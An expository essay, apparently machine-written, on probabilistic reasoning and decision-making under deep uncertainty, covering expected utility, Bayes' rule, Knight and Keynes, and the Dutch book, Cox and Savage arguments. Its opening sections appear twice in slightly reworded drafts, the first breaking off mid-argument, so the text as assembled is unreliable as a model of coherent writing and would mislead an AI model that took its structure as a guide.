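# Probabilistic reasoning and decision-making under deep uncertainty

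## Acts, states, probabilities and kinds of uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. On the standard account, a rational agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and chooses the option whose possible results, weighted by their probabilities, are best on average. Uncertainty is deep when nobody can defend any particular probabilities, and the people concerned may also lack an agreed model or a full list of what might happen. Long-range climate policy is the usual example.

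Economists have long disagreed about whether the standard account still applies in such situations. In 1921, the economists Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, and John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, separately argued that some uncertainty has no numerical measure. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, a survey of the dispute, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) write that since the middle of the twentieth century economic theorists have largely held that any uncertainty can and should be assigned a probability. Gilboa and Marinacci think this requirement is too strong.

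### Choosing by expected utility

An *act* is something the agent can choose, a *state* is a way the world may be, and an *outcome* is what results from the two together. Somebody leaving the house can take an umbrella or leave it behind, and the day may be wet or dry, which makes two acts, two states and four outcomes. The agent picks the act and has no influence over the state. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights. Suppose the numbers are these:

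| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters. Doubling them all, or adding five to each, changes no decision.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the agent's credence in rain is 0.3, its credence in a dry day should be 0.7, and the *expected utility* of each act is the average of its utilities, weighted by these credences:

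$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 8 = 7.4$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 10 = 7.0$$

So the agent should take the umbrella. The general rule is to choose an act $a$ with the highest expected utility, $EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$, where the sum runs over the states $s$.

The agent in this example does not need to be sure of the figure 0.3, because the two acts tie at a credence of 0.25 and any higher credence favours the umbrella. Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God, published in 1670 and treated by Gilboa and Marinacci as the birth of decision theory, also works without a precise probability. Pascal's acts are a pious and a worldly life, his states are that God exists or does not, and he counts the outcome of piety, if God exists, as infinitely good. An infinite utility multiplied by any positive credence is still infinite, while the expected utility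 of a worldly life has a finite upper limit. Pascal therefore needs only a probability above zero. Few decisions are so lopsided, and when the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range, it matters a good deal which probability the agent uses.

### The probability axioms and Bayes' rule

Probability has had two meanings from the start. It can mean how often something happens when the same trial is repeated many times, as with dice, or how strongly someone believes something, which doesn't require repeated trials. Pascal's wager requires the second meaning, as does most of what follows.

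For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the axioms in this form:

- No possibility has a credence below 0.
- The credences of all the possibilities add up to 1.
- The credence of a proposition is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which it is true.

Credences that meet these conditions are *coherent*. A person who is 0.3 confident of rain and 0.8 confident of a dry day is not coherent, because the two sum to 1.1. Coherent credences can still be far from *calibrated*, which means that stated probabilities agree with frequencies. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

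Learning calls for one more norm. Let the agent consult a barometer before going out, and suppose that the barometer falls before 80% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. With a credence of 0.3 in rain there are now four possibilities:

| | Barometer falls | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dry | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The agent looks, and the reading is steady. It drops the two possibilities in the left-hand column to zero and scales up the two that survive by a common factor until they sum to 1. They summed to 0.62, so the credence in rain becomes 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. Philosophers call this procedure *conditionalization*. A dry day was a little over nine times as probable as a wet one among the surviving possibilities before the rescaling, and it still is afterwards, as it should be, since the steady reading is equally true in both. Bayes' rule is the same operation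 in one line. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.62} \approx 0.10$$

where $P(H \mid E)$ is read "the probability of $H$ given $E$". The new credence is below the threshold of 0.25, and the umbrella can stay at home.

The original 0.3, called the *prior*, came from neither the axioms nor Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after seeing a hundred ravens, all black, a coherent agent may become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending entirely on its prior, even though most people would expect another black one. Subjective Bayesians accept this dependence on the prior and allow any coherent one. Objective Bayesians add further conditions, the best known being the principle of indifference, which requires the agent to spread its credence evenly over certain possibilities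 unless it has a reason to do otherwise. Which possibilities these should be has long been controversial.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

*Risk* is uncertainty in which the agent knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under *ambiguity*, the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In an example from Gilboa and Marinacci, John and Lisa, both 70 and both smokers, want to know their chance of heart disease over the next ten years. Each enters the same data into five online calculators run by medical bodies. John's results range from 25% to 53% and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. The results differ because the researchers had to choose which variables to include, which database to use and how to fit the model. If extra insurance is worth its price only above a risk of, say, 40%, whether John should buy it depends on which calculator he uses.

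*Deep uncertainty* extends to the model itself. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy research institute RAND, says it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the driving forces in a system, the probability distributions over the key variables, or the value of the different outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough under this definition, so ten economists with precise but incompatible forecasts leave a finance minister deeply uncertain even if each economist feels sure. The definition also covers disputes about values, which the umbrella table excluded by taking the utilities as given.

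*Unawareness* is the condition of not having thought of some of the possibilities at all. It differs from giving them a low credence, because a possibility that never occurred to the agent has no credence and no column in the decision table. Leaving out possibilities can make forecasts badly wrong, as happened with the Channel Tunnel. Most of the studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response, and twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry as many passengers as they had predicted. Some of the forecasters may have thought of cheap flights and dismissed them, but the effect was much the same for anyone relying on the forecasts.

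Other writers classify uncertainty differently. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean ambiguity in the sense above, where people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Knight's own distinction is slightly different.

### Knight and Keynes

Knight wanted to explain why profit exists. Under perfect competition, the price of a good should fall to its cost. A hazard that a business can measure does not prevent this, because the business can treat it as a cost. A champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles will burst adds the loss to the price. A single homeowner cannot do this with the danger of fire, but an insurer covering thousands of houses can. Only a hazard that nobody can measure could therefore make profit possible. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for this kind and called the measurable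 kind "risk".

Later in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight sorted probability judgments by what they were based on. One can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer has to use records of past fires to judge what share of a town's buildings will burn, because no principle exists for calculating it. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because the case is too unlike any other to belong to a useful class. Knight called judgments of this last kind "estimates".

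Knight held that counting and estimating differ only in degree, because no two burning buildings are wholly alike and no business decision is wholly unlike every other. Readers often take him to have drawn a sharper line. He also insisted that the manufacturer forms an opinion of how likely the estimate is to be right, and acts on it, but he denied that this opinion measures anything objective. For an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion, he conceded that a man who had to bet on the colour of the next ball would have to treat the chances as equal. The economist Daniel Ellsberg later made urns of this sort famous, because many people refuse to bet that way. So one can accept nearly everything in Knight and still hold that a rational agent needs a credence for every state.

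Keynes is harder to reconcile with that view, because his claim is about rational belief itself. He took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and argued that this relation often has no number. Certain marks in a picture make it more probable that a given painter painted it, but saying they make this two or three times as probable would be meaningless. In other cases, two probabilities can't even be ranked. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he wrote, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

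He explains that calling one probability greater than another means that it lies nearer to certainty on the same ordered path, and that more than one path runs from impossibility to certainty. Probabilities based on two bodies of evidence that differ by one favourable fact lie on the same path, but those based on a barometer and on clouds may lie on different paths.

An obvious objection is that these probabilities have numerical values that we just don't know. Keynes answered this objection, and I think his answer is the best part of the chapter.

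## Acts, states, probabilities and kinds of uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. On the standard account, a rational agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and takes the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by their probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend any particular probabilities, and the people concerned may also lack an agreed model of the problem or a full list of what might happen. Long-range climate policy is the usual example.

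Economists have long disagreed about whether the standard account still applies in such situations. In 1921, Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* and John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* separately argued that some uncertainty cannot be measured numerically. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011), a survey of the dispute, reports that since the middle of the twentieth century economic theorists have largely held that any uncertainty can and should be given a probability. Gilboa and Marinacci themselves think this view is too demanding.

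### Choosing by expected utility

An *act* is something the agent can choose, a *state* is a way the world may be, and an *outcome* is what results from the two together. Somebody leaving the house can take an umbrella or leave it behind, and the day may be wet or dry, which makes two acts, two states and four outcomes. The agent picks the act and has no influence over the state. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights. Suppose the numbers are these:

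| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters. Doubling them all, or adding five to each, changes no decision.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the agent's credence in rain is 0.3, its credence in a dry day should be 0.7, and the *expected utility* of each act is the average of its utilities, weighted by these credences:

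$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 8 = 7.4$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 10 = 7.0$$

So the agent should take the umbrella. The general rule is to compute $EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$ for every act $a$, summing over the states $s$, and to choose an act with the highest $EU$.

The two acts tie at a credence of 0.25 and any higher credence favours the umbrella, so the agent in this example does not need to be sure of the figure 0.3. Blaise Pascal used the same feature in his wager on the existence of God, which appeared in print in 1670 and which Gilboa and Marinacci treat as the birth of decision theory. Pascal's acts are a pious and a worldly life, his states are that God exists or does not, and he counts the outcome of piety, if God exists, as infinitely good. An infinite utility multiplied by any positive credence is still infinite, while the expected utility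 of a worldly life is finite. Pascal therefore only has to assume that the probability of God's existence is above zero. Few decisions come out the same at every positive probability, and when the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range, it matters a good deal which number the agent uses.

### The probability axioms and Bayes' rule

Probability has had two meanings from the start. It can refer to how often something happens over many repetitions of the same trial, as with dice, or to how strongly someone believes something, which requires no repetition. Pascal's wager requires the second meaning, as do credences in general.

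For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the axioms in this form:

- No possibility has a credence below 0.
- The credences of all the possibilities add up to 1.
- The credence of a proposition is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which it is true.

Credences that meet these conditions are *coherent*. A person who is 0.3 confident of rain and 0.8 confident of a dry day is not coherent, because the two sum to 1.1. Coherence does not ensure accuracy or *calibration*, which is the agreement of stated probabilities with frequencies. It rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

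Learning calls for one more norm. Let the agent consult a barometer before going out, and suppose that the barometer falls before 80% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. With a credence of 0.3 in rain there are now four possibilities:

| | Barometer falls | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dry | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The agent looks, and the reading is steady. It drops the two possibilities in the left-hand column to zero and scales up the two that survive by a common factor until they sum to 1. They summed to 0.62, so the credence in rain becomes 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. Philosophers call this procedure *conditionalization*. Before the rescaling, "steady and dry" was a little over nine times as probable as "steady and wet", and it still is afterwards, as it should be, since the steady reading cannot tell the two apart. Bayes' rule is the same operation in one line.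 For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.62} \approx 0.10$$

where $P(H \mid E)$ stands for the probability of $H$ given $E$. The new credence is below the threshold of 0.25, and the umbrella can stay at home.

The original 0.3, which Bayesians call the *prior*, came from neither the axioms nor Bayes' rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coherent agent's prior determines whether seeing a hundred black ravens and no others should raise or lower its credence that the next raven will be black. Some coherent priors lower it, although most people would expect another black raven. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further conditions, the best known being the principle of indifference, under which an agent should spread its credence evenly over certain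 possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

*Risk* is uncertainty in which the agent knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under *ambiguity*, the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of John and Lisa, a couple of 70-year-old smokers who want to know their chance of heart disease over the next ten years. They enter their data into five online calculators from medical institutions and get estimates ranging from 25% to 53% for John and from 11% to 27% for Lisa. The researchers behind each calculator had to choose which variables to include, which database to use and how to fit the model, and each choice had reasonable alternatives. If extra insurance is worth its price only above a risk of, say, 40%, whether John should buy it depends on which calculator he uses.

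*Deep uncertainty* extends to the model itself. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy research institute RAND, defines it as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the driving forces in a system, the probability distributions over the key variables, or the value of the different outcomes. Under this definition, disagreement alone is enough. A finance minister given precise but incompatible forecasts by ten economists faces deep uncertainty, even if each economist feels sure. The definition also covers disputes about values, which do not appear in the umbrella table because its utilities were given in advance.

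*Unawareness* means not having thought of some of the possibilities. It differs from giving them a low credence, because a possibility that never occurred to the agent has no credence and no column in the table. Marchau, Walker and colleagues, in the *Introduction* to a 2019 handbook on decisions under deep uncertainty, report that most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. The forecasts were too high as a result, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, its traffic still had not reached the predicted level. Some of the forecasters may have thought of cheap flights and dismissed them, but the effect on anyone relying on the forecasts was much the same.

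Other writers classify uncertainty differently. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein (2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, which is ambiguity in the sense above. Knight himself drew a slightly different distinction.

### Uncertainty without numbers

Knight wanted to explain why profit exists. Under perfect competition, the price of a good should fall to its cost. A hazard that a business can measure does not prevent this, because the business can count it as a cost. A champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles will burst adds the loss to the price. The owner of one house cannot treat the danger of fire this way, but an insurer that covers thousands of houses can. Profit can therefore arise only from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Knight called the measurable kind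 "risk" and reserved the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

Later in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he sorted probability judgments by their basis. One can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer has no principle from which to calculate what share of a town's buildings will burn, and has to count past fires in the records. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can neither calculate nor count, because the case is too unlike any other to belong to a useful class. He called judgments of this last kind "estimates".

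Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than later uses of his name suggest. He held that counting and estimating differ only in degree, because no two buildings are wholly alike and no business decision is wholly unlike every other. He also insisted that a manufacturer forms an opinion of how likely his estimate is to be right, and acts on it, but he denied that this opinion measures an objective chance. He even conceded that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to treat the two colours as equally likely in a wager. (The economist Daniel Ellsberg later made such urns famous, because many people decline to bet that way.) So one can accept nearly all of Knight's account and still hold that a rational agent needs a credence for every state.

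Keynes is harder to reconcile with that view, because his claim is about rational belief itself. He took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and argued that this relation often has no number. For example, certain marks in a picture make it more probable that a given painter made it, but saying they make it two or three times as probable would be meaningless. Sometimes probabilities cannot even be ranked. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. Keynes explained this by arguing that probabilities lie on more than one ordered path between impossibility and certainty, and that one probability exceeds another only if it is nearer to certainty on the same path.

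Keynes rejected the view that every probability has a number and we are merely ignorant of some of them. If new evidence later permits a number, he argued, that number is the probability on the new evidence, and we cannot infer from it what the old evidence supported. New evidence can also make a number unavailable. The historian Edward Gibbon worked out his prospects of life from actuarial tables. Had he then seen a doctor, he would have known more about his health but lost the precise figure, because the tables did not cover a man with his particular symptoms.

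Defenders of precise credences will add that the walker under the black clouds must still take the umbrella or leave it, and so acts as if the probability of rain were above or below some threshold. Keynes accepted that the walker must act, but thought it rational to choose on a whim rather than waste time debating, in which case we can infer nothing about the walker's beliefs from the choice. Much of the later argument over whether rational beliefs must be probabilities is about whether beliefs can be inferred from choices in this way.

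Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the point to economic life. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, or about the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead.

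### A scale of levels

Analysts who advise governments on floods, transport or energy need finer distinctions than the one between risk and uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues set out a scale of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance, neither of which can be reached.

| Level | What the agent has | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future, with small errors | The arrival of the mail |
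| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | Which supermarket line to join |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | An umbrella kept in the car in case of rain |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and many possible models | A choice of profession, with many possible careers in view |
| 4b | Only the knowledge that it does not know | The same choice, if an invention nobody has imagined will decide how it turns out |

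Level 4 is deep uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues give choosing a spouse and choosing a profession as examples but don't assign them to 4a or 4b, and the career that spans both in the table is only an illustration. Analysts use different tools at each level. At Level 1 they vary a model's inputs slightly to see whether the answer changes. At Level 2 they use ordinary statistics. At Level 3 they write a handful of scenarios and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, which fails if the true future is not among those scenarios.

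Level 2 corresponds roughly to risk and Level 3 to ambiguity. Unawareness fits the scale poorly. An agent at Level 4b knows that its list is incomplete, but someone who has unknowingly overlooked a possibility will believe they are at Level 1 or 2, as the tunnel's forecasters presumably did.

A more basic difficulty is that placing a problem at Level 3 or above assumes that no probabilities are available, which Bayesians dispute. Some climate scientists say that uncertainty about future emissions rules out reliable probabilities for future climates. Others reply, as Marchau and colleagues report, that if experts do not give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. This is a strong practical reason for experts to state probabilities, but it does not show that those probabilities would be well founded.

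### Ideal, feasible and actual reasoning

People who argue about uncertainty often confuse three questions: what an ideal agent ought to believe, what an agent with limited time and memory can work out, and what actual agents do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* deals with the criteria that an agent's preferences and related attitudes should satisfy in any circumstances. On this view, expected utility is a standard for judging a choice and doesn't prescribe how to reach it. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* stresses that an agent can meet this standard without having the concept of expected utility. Someone who picks up an umbrella out of habit, for example, may make the same choice that an expected utility calculation would recommend.

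Thirty yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, more than a billion, and a coherent agent needs a credence for each one unless it finds some structure that reduces the work. Knight remarked that only an infinite intelligence could grasp all the combinations of objects that might bear on a decision. Keynes built human limits into the norm, so that the rational degree of belief is the one that human powers of reasoning can lead to. Most Bayesians leave these limits out of the norm and treat them as a reason why we fall short of it.

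Knight observed that people tend to ramble mentally for a while and then find that their minds are made up. Keynes described investors who treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current prices correctly reflect future prospects, and copy one another, but he did not recommend that they do so.

Arguments that credences must obey the probability axioms are about the ideal agent, as are theories that represent belief by a set of probability functions instead of one, and the choice rules that go with them. Work on robust planning, simple rules and artificial agents with incomplete models is mainly about what is feasible. Experiments on people and other primates, brain recordings and tests of language models are about what actual agents do. The statistician Leonard Savage restricted his theory to "small worlds", in which an agent can consider every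 relevant contingency in advance. This restriction is about both the ideal and the feasible, since he was stating a norm and admitting how far anyone could follow it.

Answering one of these questions seldom settles another. Most subjects in an experiment may avoid unknown odds and all be mistaken, and a proof about ideal agents doesn't show that a person could do the calculations. Objections to precise probabilities also address different questions. A faster computer could in principle remove the objection that the calculation takes too long. Gilboa and Marinacci argue instead that when an agent has no good reason to prefer one probability to another, picking one arbitrarily and basing an important decision on it does not make the agent more rational. Unlimited computing power would not remove this objection, because John's five calculators could still disagree.

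## Arguments that rational beliefs must be probabilities

The best-known arguments that credences should obey the probability axioms each start from a requirement that seems hard to reject, such as never accepting a guaranteed loss. A theorem then shows that only credences that obey the axioms, or choices that fit such credences, meet the requirement. Most of the dispute is about the premises, and about whether the conclusion applies to an agent's beliefs or only to its actions.

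### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition A and also 0.6 in not-A. One ticket pays 1 if A is true, another pays 1 if A is false, and the agent regards 0.60 as a fair price for each. It buys both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.20. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1, and the agent would again lose 0.20.

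The bookmaker can use similar bets to exploit prices that are not additive. Let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true, and let the agent's prices for tickets on A, on B and on "A or B" be $a$, $b$ and $c$. The separate tickets together pay exactly what the combined ticket pays. If $a + b$ is more than $c$, the bookmaker sells the agent the separate tickets, buys the combined ticket from the agent and keeps the difference. If $c$ is larger, the bookmaker does the reverse. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) proves more generally that betting prices between 0 and 1 form a probability function if they allow no Dutch book.

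Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the argument in the 1920s and 1930s, needed three premises to get from prices to rational belief:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is the price at which it will both buy and sell a ticket on it.
2. Bets that are fair one at a time are still fair in combination.
3. A rational agent does not accept bets that are certain to lose.

*"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule* (2013) defines a fair price as one at which the agent must be willing to trade any number of tickets, alongside any other fair bets. Hardly anyone is willing to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hates the anxiety of gambling and turns down even cheap bets on things she is confident of. The philosopher David Christensen and others reply that the bets only reveal a fault that is there anyway. A pair of tickets on A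 and not-A is worth exactly 1, but an agent that values each ticket at 0.60 values the pair at 1.20, even if it never bets.

This deals with the reluctant gambler, but it still relies on the first two premises. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might pay no more than 0.40 for a ticket on heads and no more than 0.40 for one on tails, yet pay 0.95 for the pair, because one of the two must win. She also won't sell at 0.40, so no bookmaker can profit from her. Theories that give an agent separate buying and selling prices allow for people like her. De Finetti's version of the game does not. As Terenin and Draper (2015) describe it in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, the agent has to name one price, and its opponent then decides who buys and who sells. Under those rules only coherent prices are safe. But a price that someone names because the rules demand one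 may be only her best move in the game, and the argument gives her no reason to have had a single price beforehand.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some evidence, is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. With some conditions on smoothness, he concluded that plausibilities are probabilities, possibly on a different scale. (Odds are an example, since anyone can convert them into probabilities.)

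Most of the work in the proof comes from the rule for "and". Call this rule $F$, and consider three propositions. One can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first, and the answers should agree:

$$F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)$$

If this holds for all numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $F$ is smooth enough, then $F$ must be multiplication on some scale, as in probability theory.

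Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, pointed out that Cox's reasoning establishes the equation only for numbers that actually occur together among the agent's beliefs. With finitely many possibilities, there are finitely many such triples. He constructed an agent with twelve possibilities in four groups of three. The agent weighs them as a probability function would, except that whenever its evidence leaves the whole of the last group open, it moves a tiny weight $\delta$ from one member of that group to another. In this agent's beliefs,

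$$F(F(\tfrac{3}{5},\tfrac{5}{11}),\tfrac{11}{19}) = F(\tfrac{3}{11},\tfrac{11}{19}) = \tfrac{3}{19}$$

$$F(\tfrac{3}{5},F(\tfrac{5}{11},\tfrac{11}{19})) = F(\tfrac{3}{5},\tfrac{5}{19}) = \tfrac{3-\delta}{19}$$

Ordinary multiplication gives 3/19 both times. The discrepancy does not produce a contradiction, because each step uses a different group and no single chain of propositions contains all three numbers. The agent's $F$ is smooth, but no change of scale turns its beliefs into probabilities.

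Cox's original paper closes the gap by explicitly assuming the equation for all numbers, as Halpern concedes in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. Halpern thinks this makes the theorem less persuasive, because the assumption already makes $F$ equivalent to multiplication after rescaling. The mathematician Jeff Paris closed the gap in another way, by requiring the agent's beliefs to come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers. That takes infinitely many propositions, so his theorem does not cover a pair of dice. Adding an endless series of coin tosses to the dice would provide enough propositions, but the agent would then need beliefs about tosses that it has no interest in. Terenin and Draper propose an axiom that requires the rules to still work if the same situation occurs again.

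Some such requirement seems fair for an ideal agent, whose way of reasoning should still work when a coin toss is added to the things it reasons about. So Halpern's example probably weakens Cox's proof more than his conclusion. The assumption that plausibility is a single real number is harder to defend, because it implies that any two plausibilities can be ranked. Keynes denied this with his example of the high barometer and the black clouds. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay by a critic of Bayesianism, quotes a guide to the theorem by Kevin Van Horn, who calls this assumption arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesian and other approaches. Van Horn reports that the physicist E. T. Jaynes, the theorem's best-known advocate, defended the assumption on pragmatic grounds. The versions of the theorem that Halpern knew also exclude a doctor who distinguishes only "unlikely",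 "possible" and "likely", because they require infinitely many grades of belief.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 starts from an agent's preferences among acts and derives probabilities and utilities together. His main postulates, in plain words, are these:

- *Ordering.* Of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent (completeness), and if it prefers the first of three acts to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third (transitivity).
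- *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same outcome whenever a certain event does not occur, the preference between them depends only on what happens when it does.
- *Monotonicity.* Improving the outcome of an act in some event makes the act better.
- *Comparable bets.* An agent that would rather stake one prize on rain than on snow would do the same with any other prize.

The remaining postulates are more technical. One of them ensures that the agent can divide the states as finely as it needs to.

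Under the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes they share. For example, if two train tickets for different departures both come with a full refund in case of a strike, the choice between them should depend on the journeys, and replacing both refunds with the same voucher should not change it. Many people violate the principle when they don't know the odds.

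An agent's probabilities can be measured by comparing bets. If an agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on two heads in a row from a fair coin, but would rather stake it on one head than on rain, its probability of rain lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Comparisons with longer runs of tosses narrow the interval. Savage proved that an agent that satisfies all his postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function. According to Gilboa's *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), such theorems convinced economists that people who can't calculate a probability are still likely to behave as if they had one.

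"As if" is an important qualification. The theorem establishes that some probability function fits the agent's preferences, which might be true of an agent that follows habits and has no credences at all. The probability function is also unique only on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Take the umbrella example, where a credence of 0.3 in rain gave expected utilities of 7.4 and 7.0. Now double the credence in rain to 0.6, halve the utilities on wet days, and multiply those on dry days by 1.75:

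$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 14 = 7.4$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 17.5 = 7.0$$

The two agents will make the same choices whenever the payoffs depend on the weather, even though one thinks rain is twice as probable as the other does.

An economist may answer that beliefs are only a device for describing choices, so it doesn't matter which beliefs the agent "really" has. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that in unfamiliar situations, however, a rational agent forms beliefs before preferences. Suppose Bob must choose between a sure outcome and a gamble on a nuclear war in Asia in the next five years. If he is rational, he will first consider how likely the war is and then form a preference, so his preferences cannot be the source of his beliefs.

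Completeness is the most disputed of Savage's postulates. The economist Robert Aumann, who doubted it even as an ideal, developed a theory of utility without it in 1962. Gilboa and colleagues point out that transitivity and the sure-thing principle help an agent to reason from preferences it has to new ones. Completeness requires the agent to have a preference but gives no reason to prefer either option. It also requires the agent to rank far more acts than the two available. If each state specifies which of the four umbrella outcomes would follow from each of the two acts, there are 16 states. Savage's acts include every way of assigning an outcome to each state, so the agent must rank 4¹⁶ acts, or more than four billion.

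The standard reply is right that nobody can avoid choosing, because waiting is also an act. But Savage needs choices that are complete and also satisfy the sure-thing principle, and having to choose doesn't guarantee that they do both. Gilboa distinguishes the preferences an agent could justify to any reasonable person from the choices it actually makes. The justifiable preferences can meet strict standards of consistency but leave many pairs of acts unranked. The actual choices cover every pair, but some are almost arbitrary, so he suggests holding them to weaker standards.

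### Accuracy

A Dutch book seems to give only a practical reason for having coherent credences, and some philosophers wanted a reason related to truth. James Joyce gave one in 1998 by treating a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) and asking how far off the estimates are.

A common measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). Whether or not A is true, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. On a graph, the coherent pairs form the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the point on it nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there brings the agent closer to both ends of the line, and so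 closer to the truth in either case. The same construction works for any finite number of propositions. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every state, and no coherent set has such a rival. If it is irrational to hold credences when one can know in advance that others are more accurate, rational credences are coherent.

The result depends on how errors are scored. If one adds up the errors without squaring them, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both score 1, and the argument fails. With three possibilities, credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while credences of 0 in each, which are incoherent, have a total error of 1 whichever possibility is true. Someone trying to minimize unsquared error would therefore give up these coherent credences for incoherent ones.

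Defenders of the argument reject this score because it is not *strictly proper*. Under a strictly proper score, an agent with coherent credences expects its own credences to do better than any others. Someone 70% confident of rain expects an unsquared error of 0.42 from a credence of 0.7 but only 0.30 from a credence of 1, so she expects to do better by exaggerating. With squared errors, the figures are 0.21 and 0.30, so she expects to do best by staying at 0.7. The theorem holds for a wide class of strictly proper scores, including the Brier score.

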